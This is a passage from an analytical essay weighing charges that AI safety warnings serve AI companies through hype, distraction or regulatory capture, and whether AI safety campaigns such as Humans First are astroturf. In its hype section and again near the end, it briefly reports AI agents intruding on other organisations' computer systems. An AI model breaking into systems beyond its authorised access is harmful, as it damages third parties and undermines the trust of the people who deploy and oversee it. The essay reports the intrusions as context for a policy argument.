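A month later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has many readers in AI safety, defended the companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) distinguishes three accusations: that the companies are advertising their products, that they are distracting people from harms AI already does, and that they want rules that shut out competitors. Each needs its own test, because a company has different reasons to frighten people when it wants customers than when it wants a law.

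### Hype

Critics who accuse AI companies of hype think the companies sell AI by stressing its dangers, much as an arms manufacturer can sell a missile by stressing how destructive it is. On this view, customers will assume that a system capable of killing everyone can also do routine office work. A related complaint is that the warnings exaggerate what AI is. An article in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the newsletter of the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, ridicules the idea that "piles of linear algebra" will acquire consciousness and agency once they are big enough. The article argues that people who worry about a model's size overlook the creative work that companies stole to train it and the workers they exploited to clean up its output.

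The charge that AI safety serves the AI companies was easier to believe when the dangers were hypothetical. By October 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. A bank that learns of such an intrusion may hesitate to give an agent access to its customers' accounts.

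Danger may appeal more to investors, who might pay extra for a share in the most powerful technology in the world. But in September Altman dropped OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public in 2026, citing the alarm over safety. He may have had other reasons, such as cheap Chinese competition. Still, a company that spreads fear to raise its share price would not normally cancel the sale when the fear takes hold.

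### Distraction

In 2023 the distraction charge came mostly from AI ethics researchers. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the fixation on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian called the talk of cataclysm "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely these disasters were.

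AI companies would gain from neglect of present harms because rules about those harms cost them money now. A law that made developers pay for the books and pictures they train on would affect every model on sale, while a law about superintelligence might not affect anything for years.

Many AI researchers care about these nearer problems. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 of them from the summer of 2024. Only one in four thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. When asked which harms AI could do, the researchers and the British public put the same three at the top: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

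It is less clear that talk of extinction makes anyone forget these harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. The experiments only partly address Raji's point, however, because readers can worry about several things at once, while a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings.

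### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the firms it should restrain. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes, and Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the law. Smaller rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it hard to win customers from the best-known brand, Philip Morris's Marlboro.

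Licensing could do the same for AI. Suppose a licence to build advanced models costs $10 million in testing and legal fees. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank could not enter the market. Raji told Politico that licensing would strengthen existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, predicted the opposite. He said rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources, and start-ups would gain an advantage because they build less dangerous systems. He is right about a start-up that makes an app for booking dental appointments, but not about one that hopes to overtake OpenAI. Much also depends on how the law defines an advanced model, because the cost of training a model of any given ability falls quickly. A fixed definition that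 covers three large companies this year may cover thirty smaller ones in a few years.

Critics of AI safety on the right most often allege regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists in the American South wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it because they sold more when the shops were shut. If AI safety researchers are like the Baptists, AI companies can profit from their work even if every researcher is sincere.

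The newest version of the charge is about open models. Chinese companies have released models that do much of what Claude and ChatGPT do for a fraction of the cost. Legum quotes Roger McNamee, another venture capitalist, who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are in "panic mode" and want the government to ban such competitors in the name of safety.

A safety law could shut out an AI company's competitors without naming them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and the company can no longer monitor the model's users or withdraw it. A law that required developers to monitor users and be able to withdraw their models would in effect ban open models. People who fear that terrorists will use AI have a good reason to want such a law, and so do companies that sell access to closed models.

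Amodei's proposals only partly fit the charge that AI safety serves the AI companies. He wants outside evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" to the leading companies' models and training, which would burden the companies more than it would benefit them. He also wants the companies to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition authorities would normally object to such an agreement among an industry's largest companies, and they might have to make an exception for AI.

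### Ties between donors and companies

The suspicion also rests on financial and family ties, most of which Politico set out in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Levine said the grant was for safety work and bought no shares, though Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In 2016, Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana.

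There were more ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Other early investors included Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Jason Matheny of RAND and Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism were trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and once shared a home with her brother Dario.

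Several of these ties have since ended. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, Matheny gave up his trusteeship at the end of 2023, and Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024. The administrators of Bankman-Fried's bankrupt exchange sold its Anthropic shares the same year. Karnofsky's marriage matters less for the grantmaker now that he no longer works there. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is the most important tie in 2026. He promised in 2023 that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work", and has since reportedly moved Anthropic shares into a non-profit. If he keeps the promise, he will not personally profit from making people afraid of AI. But his philanthropy will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers, so the AI safety groups that depend on it have an indirect interest in the company's success.

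Some donors defend this arrangement. In the LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one investor describes a policy of "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and says Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have followed similar policies. The investor argues that famous AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing to invest would hardly slow them down. That may be true, but a donor who owns shares in a company still has a reason to want it to do well.

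### Do independent experts worry as much?

Alexander first argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried as those who work there. His main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Katja Grace, who later proposed the campaign group Firebell, led the survey. More than half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and about 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

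*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a peer-reviewed journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the previous round of the same survey, from October 2023. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. For the wording that Alexander quotes, the figure was 47%. The median answer to that question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Alexander's "over half" is close to the earlier result, but a writer who wanted to reassure people could report the median from the same kind of data.

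Despite the worry, most researchers did not want to slow down. When Grace and colleagues asked them which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. Researchers may have changed their minds since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But the two surveys asked different people different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain.

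One of critics' two main objections to Grace's survey is that worried people may have been more likely to reply. Only 15% of the researchers contacted did so, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both large donors to AI safety, funded the survey. But the invitations described the subject only vaguely, respondents received $50, and only about one in ten said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. An audience that knows the subject in advance gives very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of people who came to hear about AI risk at Harvard, found a median estimate of around 50% before the event began.

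The other objection is that the question itself creates the worry. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 results when they were released, and Grace answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on her methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. When they asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing about AI that most worried them, only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control, which are also concerns of AI safety. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

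Both surveys can be right, because people can take a risk seriously without it being their main worry. An American has roughly a one in a hundred chance of dying in a road accident at some point, but if a pollster asks what worries her most, she will probably mention her rent. The low figure does suggest that many researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10% do not think about it often.

The important comparison for Alexander's argument is between people inside and outside the companies, but Grace's headline figures combine them. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the two groups and found that researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This supports Alexander better than his own evidence does, because if the hype charge were true, we would expect the opposite. But the survey covered ordinary researchers in 2024, not the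 executives who make speeches.

Alexander also points to individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both warn of catastrophe. LeCun, who does not, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander is wrong to say that Hinton had no connection with a major AI company, since he worked for Google until 2023. But Hinton left before he began to campaign, which is hard to explain as marketing. It is also hard to explain as marketing why Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to promise not to criticise it, when refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares.

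People who leave AI companies are not always independent of their former colleagues. Paul Christiano, for example, served as one of Anthropic's first trustees after he left OpenAI. Many others share friends and donors with their former colleagues. They have no salary to protect, but agreement among people is weaker evidence when they formed their opinions together.

### Warnings from before the companies existed

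Alexander's second argument is about timing. In October 2013 Amodei joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a discussion, 62 pages long in transcript, about how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. OpenAI did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that competing companies might neglect safety and that he hoped to make them cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

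Altman has a similar record. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

These records refute the claim that the companies invented the danger once they had something to sell. They are less useful for judging the remedies the companies propose. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 can still prefer the law that suits his company, perhaps without noticing. Altman's views on regulation have changed with his circumstances. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that companies should need a licence to build AI above a certain level of ability. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article from May 2026, reports that this idea had disappeared from OpenAI's public positions by early 2025.

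Anthropic never supported licensing. One of its founders, Jack Clark, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". One leading company therefore supported the licensing plans that Raji and Venkatasubramanian criticised that autumn, while another opposed them.

### Would such a plot make sense?

Alexander's third argument is that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". Events since September mostly support this. President Trump rejected a slowdown and complained of "negative forces" raising the subject. In the five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and voters who think this are unlikely to reward the companies responsible. A company that wanted friendly regulation could have sought it in a less risky way than by publicly warning that its product might end civilisation.

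A plot by AI companies to feign concern about safety would also have needed many participants. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. It is hard to believe that more than a thousand people were pretending and that none of them has admitted it.

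This argument has gaps too. Companies do adopt foolish strategies, and a warning can benefit a company without anyone having planned it. A warning can also hurt the industry but help one firm. Volvo could gain from people's fear of car crashes, a real danger, because it was known for making safe cars. Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, so a buyer who becomes nervous about AI has a reason to choose Claude over ChatGPT.

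### Election spending in 2026

In 2026, the people who run the leading AI companies spent money on candidates who support AI safety rules and on candidates who oppose them, but much more on the opponents. If such rules protected their companies, one would expect them to spend more on the supporters.

Leading the Future, the industry's network of political committees, had more than $140 million in contributions and commitments by May 2026, according to *The Influence Machine*. Besides Brockman, the donors included Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. On the other side, Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. Public First Action campaigns for transparency, but it also passed at least $5.5 million from donors it did not name to political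 committees.

Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety, and then ran for Congress. By May, one of its committees had spent more than $4.4 million against him, while Public First Action had spent about $600,000 in his support. The advertisements against him accused him of helping with deportations because he had once worked at Palantir, rather than attacking his law, although a Palantir co-founder was among Leading the Future's donors.

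The money did not achieve much. In November, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly in the midterms and pro-safety groups had done well. AI seemed to have decided few races beyond some local ones.

This spending is strong evidence against the idea that the AI industry as a whole wants safety laws to protect it from competition. OpenAI began to distance itself from Leading the Future in May, but its president was still one of the network's main donors. The suspicion could still apply to Anthropic, which did pay for the side that wants regulation. Anthropic may sincerely want the laws, expect to comply with them more easily than its rivals, or both.

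### The statement against Anthropic

In November 2026 part of AI safety publicly criticised the company it has the closest ties to. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", three weeks after Anthropic filed to go public. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

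*DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin 2026) describes a conference panel where the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, went further and called for a pause in training the most advanced models. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". A pause would hurt the leading companies most, because competitors could use the time to catch up.

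A lobby for Anthropic would not behave like this. The Center for AI Safety had taken money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor owned part of Anthropic, so evidently not everyone he has funded serves his financial interest. But people who want AI to develop faster also signed the statement, and it could help Anthropic's competitors. Hendrycks has advised one of them, Musk's xAI.

The day after the statement appeared, Williams made a related argument in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that the Center for AI Safety publishes. He objects to effective altruism's closeness to AI companies and also says it has become "too open to handing the future to AI", a complaint about people who would accept a future in which AI replaces humans. Hendrycks had written in the same magazine that some utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. The article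 and the statement should therefore count as one critic's campaign rather than two independent judgements.

Williams's worry about closeness is still reasonable, because closeness could influence donors even if nobody takes orders from Anthropic. A donor with friends and investments at a company may be more easily persuaded to fund research there than a protest against it. This could explain PauseAI's shortage of money, but donors may also be staying away because they agree with Leicht that a mass movement would backfire.

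### Motives and truth

AI companies may benefit from warnings about the dangers of AI, which is a good reason to seek a second opinion. But nobody can tell from the companies' motives whether the warnings are correct, just as a homeowner can't tell whether her roof leaks from the fact that a roofer wants to sell her a new one. Finding out requires examining the evidence for the dangers.

Outsiders can check some warnings about AI in the same way. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, that company can check its own records instead of relying on the developer's word. Other warnings depend on tests that only the developer can run, because only the developer has the model. The developer's motive matters much more in those cases, and also when it says that the model is safe. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun runs a company, and Andreessen has investments that strict rules might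 harm, but these interests don't make them wrong about the risk.

Accepting an AI company's warning does not require accepting a remedy that would benefit the company. Amodei could be right that AI may soon be extremely dangerous, and Raji could still be right that licences would hand the market to a few companies, including Amodei's.

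## Are its public campaigns astroturf?

Most of AI safety's public campaigns are not astroturf, because their sponsors act under their own names and the participants mean what they say. The hardest case is Humans First, a group that rallies conservatives against AI companies. Staff of the Center for AI Safety founded it, the center lent it money, and its chair has declined to say how much. Some of the people who accuse AI safety of astroturfing are political operatives with ties to the AI industry, and not all of them mention those ties.

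### What makes a campaign astroturf

In 1985 Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas, received a pile of letters promoting the insurance industry's interests and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf. The economists Lyon and Maxwell credit him with coining the term for the artificial grassroots campaigns that public relations firms create.

Some researchers use "astroturf" more broadly. *'To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts'* (Fallin, Grana and Glantz, 2014), a history of the tobacco industry's political allies, applies the term to any movement that looks grassroots but was funded, created or conceived by a corporation, interest group or public relations firm. By that definition, a tenants' association that a housing charity helped to start could be astroturf even if it printed the charity's name on every leaflet.

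In *Grassroots for Hire*, the sociologist Edward Walker studied consultants who mobilise the public for paying clients. *The Industry Behind Turbotax’s Astroturfing* (Walker 2014) reports that nearly 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, appear on at least one consultant's client list. Some advocacy groups hire these consultants too. Walker objects to deception more than to hired help. His example is Intuit, which sells tax software and would lose customers if the government prepared people's tax returns for them. Consultants recruited civil rights officials and religious leaders to argue that such a system would hurt the poor. A lawmaker would discount this argument more if it came from Intuit than from a pastor, who seems to have nothing to gain.

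Lyon and Maxwell argue that such tactics harm the people who make decisions, because they distort the information that reaches them. Suppose a senator gets a thousand letters against a bill. She will probably assume that the writers chose their own demands, that they believe what they wrote, that they cared enough to write without a subsidy, and that no hidden company is behind them. Each assumption suggests a test:

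- Does the campaign conceal its sponsor?
- Who wrote its demands?
- Do the participants hold the views they express?
- Would they act without the sponsor's money?

A campaign is astroturf if it conceals who organised it, and the other tests measure how badly that concealment misleads people. A trade union's march is not astroturf, even if the union writes the placards, pays for the coaches and brings out many members who would otherwise have stayed at home, because everybody knows that the union organised it.

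### The National Smokers Alliance

In 1993 the cigarette maker Philip Morris created the National Smokers Alliance with the help of a public relations firm, Burson-Marsteller. Fallin and colleagues found in the industry's internal documents that Philip Morris had conceived the alliance and supplied almost all its money, while presenting it as independent. The alliance's president had handled the Philip Morris account at Burson-Marsteller. According to *Burson-Marsteller and the National Smokers Alliance* (Stauber, 1994), the alliance's materials did not name its corporate funders.

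The alliance also told its members what to demand. One mailing urged hundreds of thousands of smokers to write to a federal agency against a proposed ban on smoking at work. To find members, the alliance paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed students, to sign up smokers in bars and bowling alleys. The drive's organiser said 180 recruiters in Chicago had enlisted more than 40,000 people in two months. If so, each recruiter needed only three or four signatures a day. Signing up in a bar is weak evidence that someone would write to a senator unprompted.

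Fallin and colleagues say that cigarette companies created, coordinated and paid for smokers' groups, which still had real local members in several places. Many of those members probably did dislike smoking bans, so a campaign can be astroturf even if its participants are sincere. The groups failed to stop local bans and disappeared by the early 2000s, so few members seem to have cared enough to carry on without the companies.

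The Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, is a harder case. Tobacco companies gave at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002 to Citizens for a Sound Economy, whose successor organisations trained the first Tea Party activists and wrote some of their talking points. Fallin and colleagues conclude that the Tea Party was not purely grassroots. But sponsors can lose control of a movement they helped to start. Tea Party supporters formed hundreds of local groups and voted out Republican politicians whom Republican donors wanted to keep.

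### Fellows and think tanks

*Corporate practices and health*, a study of how companies influence health policy, calls company-funded think tanks the "top down counterpart" of fake grassroots groups, and also discusses patients' groups that drug companies founded. Both think tanks and fake grassroots groups can mislead people about who is speaking. A drug company that secretly pays a professor to praise its pill also misleads people about the science, while one that secretly sets up a patients' association to demand the pill misleads them about what patients want.

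Only the patients' association is astroturf. Horizon's fellows in Congress may be part of an elite lobby, but they are not astroturf, because they offer expertise and do not claim to speak for a crowd. The same is true of the RAND scientist who circulated a licensing plan and asked for his name to stay off the public internet. He hid his part in the plan but did not pretend it had popular support.

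### Who founded Humans First

Humans First does claim popular support. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in Jordan Schachtel's The Dossier, accuses effective altruists of building the group as a "censorship vehicle" and disguising it as something conservatives could believe in. The Dossier points out that the two men who incorporated the group in California, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, worked for the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. It also says that Humans First's early Instagram posts showed almost only staff of organisations aligned with effective altruism.

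Other reporters have confirmed the main facts. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* says NBC News found that the center had "incubated" Humans First and lent it money, which the group would repay once it had raised donations. Zhang was the center's managing director. Transformer shares a major donor with the center, which might have softened its coverage, but it also reported that Humans First had not repaid the loan.

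Part of the project came from outside the center, however. Joe Allen, a writer and editor for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, was already using "Humans First" to sum up his beliefs in May 2025. He mainly opposes transhumanism and has never been convinced that AI will destroy humanity, but he thought the warnings were compelling enough to be the basis of a social movement. That year he met Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, and by his account they began discussing the group in the summer.

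Humans First opened to the public in March 2026 as a nonpartisan organisation. Alexander McCoy ran its progressive wing and Amy Kremer its conservative one. Kremer had been a prominent Tea Party organiser and later helped organise the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. In April the group relaunched as purely conservative, with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right work in "completely different" ways. In Transformer's view, the accusations of astroturfing also played a significant part, since Trump distrusts groups friendly with Democrats. McCoy left, as did Allen, who had wanted to keep the group nonpartisan.

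### Is Humans First astroturf?

Humans First has not hidden the center's role but has done little to advertise it. At a town hall in a Manhattan church in March, a reporter for Spitfire News asked where the money came from, and an organiser said that the center had incubated the group. An April article by Kremer (2026) in the *Washington Times* called for harnessing "the power of the grassroots", and its author note mentioned Humans First but not the center.

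Kremer says the group has taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, and that he had not given to the center for several years. This may be literally true, but a loan from an organisation he helped fund is still indirect support. Kremer would not tell Transformer how large the loan was, and the group did not answer when asked whether it had other funders. The group could end much of the argument by publishing both facts.

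It is harder to tell who wrote the demands. In May, Curi reported that more than 60 of Trump's allies had signed a Humans First letter asking the government to test and approve potentially dangerous models before their release. AI safety groups had wanted something similar since 2023, so the center may well have influenced the letter. But Humans First also backed Florida's AI Bill of Rights, which was Governor Ron DeSantis's idea and would require a parent's permission for a child to open a companion chatbot account. In New York it asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz has invested. By the summer it was campaigning against data centres, as many towns had begun to do without help from AI safety groups.

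None of these demands would control what an AI system may say about politics, which is what The Dossier means by censorship. The Dossier cites no document in which Humans First or the center asks for such control. Critics of social media moderation had come to see "safety" as a code word for censorship, so The Dossier assumes it is one here too.

The participants clearly believe what they say. More than fifty people came to the Manhattan town hall, among them an engineering student who feared that AI would take entry-level jobs and a therapist whose patients were asking chatbots to solve their personal dilemmas. Even The Dossier partly concedes the point, saying that the organisers "harvested" the views of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck rather than building them. Political organisers normally draw on views people already hold.

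Many participants would probably also have acted without the center's money. In February, before Humans First opened to the public, nearly 200 people gathered in a church in Richmond, Virginia, to resist AI development in their region, according to *The People VS. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026). In July, Humans First called a national day of protest. Transformer's reporter went to the protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people opposed a planned data centre in wildfire smoke and then heavy rain. Residents had already been speaking against it at council meetings. None of the people the reporter interviewed seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name, and one local organiser learned only that day that Kremer had helped to organise the January 6 rally.

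The organisation itself might not exist without the center's staff and loan, which creates a subtler risk than a hired crowd. If Humans First tells a senator that the people of Kenilworth want the government to vet AI models, it will be claiming their support for a demand they may never have heard of. Some in AI safety hope to lead people from one concern to the other. Transformer has suggested that jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance "may be the gateway" that gets existential risk onto the political agenda. This is ordinary politics if organisers are frank about it, as they were in Manhattan, where they told the audience that AI might kill everyone.

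Humans First is therefore a sponsored group with genuine supporters. It meets Fallin and colleagues' broad definition of astroturf, since an interest group helped to conceive and fund it. The narrower definition requires a concealed sponsor, which Humans First does not have, although its unnecessary silence about the loan brings it closer to meeting that definition.

Later accusations were weaker. In June, Berrien wrote in *Fake MAGA?* that the group was using a "leftist network" to set up its data-centre protests, and in July Curtis (2026) made a similar claim in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. A researcher at a conservative watchdog group objected that Humans First used a progressive fundraising platform. But if Democrats and Republicans in a town dislike the same data centre, one would expect both to protest and some left-wing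 groups to help organise the protest.

A separate group, Irreplaceable, has attracted suspicion because it pays people. It was planning an anti-AI student uprising for October, and it offered $2,000 a week for work on a media campaign that Wise (2026) called "ostensibly grassroots" in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. Paying organisers is not astroturfing, and most large environmental groups do it. Paying students to pose as unpaid protesters would be astroturfing, but a salary for campaign staff is no evidence of that.

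### The Future of Life Institute's campaigns

The Future of Life Institute has spent more than Humans First appears to have, and more openly. In February 2026 it announced Protect What's Human, a campaign that could cost up to $8 million and would begin in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin (2026) put the institute's name in the headline, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. The institute also discloses that most of its wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network.

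The institute wrote the message and paid to spread it, so the campaign is not grassroots. Its advertisements praise the "hands" that built America and target people who worry about their work and their children. These people may well agree with the advertisements, but we cannot tell from an $8 million budget how many of them would have campaigned on their own. The institute would mislead lawmakers only if it presented the results of its advertising as spontaneous public support.

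Its Pro-Human AI Declaration began more secretively. In January about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. Nguyen (2026) reports in the Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that participants said Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, had invited them. The attendee list is still private. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry, because one of its directors had noticed that companies tend to dominate such meetings.

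The institute published the declaration under its own name in March, so its sponsorship was public, although the guest list was not. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers could not attend the meeting, but she helped draft the demands and said her union had reached similar views separately. At least 94% of those at the meeting approved each principle, but the institute had chosen the guests and probably invited few people who wanted faster AI development.

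More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, according to its website. They include Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's AI division, so the declaration has some support from the industry that its organisers excluded from the discussions.

To find out whether ordinary voters agreed, the institute commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters in February. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) explains that respondents had to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle, on monopolies and concentrated power, won 69%. Such results depend on how fairly the pollster words the losing statement, and the sponsor had an interest in the answer. At 69%, the principle would probably have kept a majority under somewhat fairer wording. But the poll measured agreement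 with the principles rather than public demand for them, and the institute had already gathered its coalition before the poll.

Allen, who was at the New Orleans meeting, told Nguyen that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that people could only inspire one. The declaration is better described as an agreement among leaders than as a real or fake movement.

### Paid creators

AI safety groups also pay people who make online videos, where concealment is a greater danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced creators. At least 60% of what they post during the programme must be about AI's effects on society, which can mean workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects about AI safety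 and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month.

AI safety groups pay YouTubers because few people watch the groups' own videos. Videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One collaboration it paid for received 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, a popular science programme by the YouTuber Hank Green, which reached 1.8 million.

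Viewers need to know when a video is sponsored, because they tend to trust a favourite creator more than an advertisement. American rules require creators to disclose payment for promoting a product, but it is less clear whether they must disclose payment for promoting a political opinion. A sponsored video that names its sponsor is an advertisement. Astroturf usually imitates a crowd, but a single creator who takes the money and presents the video as a spontaneous warning comes close to it.

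Creators are also less likely than protesters to share their sponsor's views. Green said he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us all, though he takes several views seriously and wants his audience to hear them. His sponsored episode is therefore not evidence that he agrees with ControlAI. Most of the Frame fellows were new to AI safety vocabulary, and some would probably have made few videos on the subject without the fellowship. Janet Oganah, who posts mainly about AI and jobs, thought she could reach women and people of African descent who might otherwise never hear from people in AI safety.

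The fellowship sets a topic and a quota but apparently not a conclusion. Creators therefore have more freedom than they would with a script, but a quota alone can make a subject seem more popular than it is. A viewer who sees six videos about dangerous AI in a week may think everyone has suddenly started to worry about it, even if one donor paid for four of them.

### The campaign against AI safety

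AI safety's opponents face a similar accusation. After Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026, hostile posts about AI safety multiplied on X. Tyler Johnston (2026) investigated whether this was honest scepticism or an industry campaign in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the message.

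He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised the evaluation group METR or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. People had made these arguments before, but each became much more common immediately after the resignation.

Many of the most vocal accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. Some belonged to people connected to Leading the Future, to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helps fund it, or to Innovation Council Action, another industry-affiliated advocacy group. Johnston also names Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. But he found busy accounts with no known ties to the industry, including those of Mike Adams, a commentator known as the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson,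 a writer on the left who regards fears about AI as industry hype.

Johnston's evidence shows who posted what and when, but it is much weaker evidence of coordination. He searched for accounts that were spreading the attacks, so the fact that every account in his sample did so doesn't show that they were coordinated. Posts would also have risen suddenly after a huge news story if thousands of people had reacted independently. Posts by AI safety's supporters probably rose just as steeply that week, and many of those supporters work for organisations with the same donors. To show coordination, an investigator would need evidence of payments, shared drafts or instructions that people received before they posted.

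Johnston is not neutral either. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. This gives him a reason to suspect the industry, but the posts he collected are public, so others can check them.

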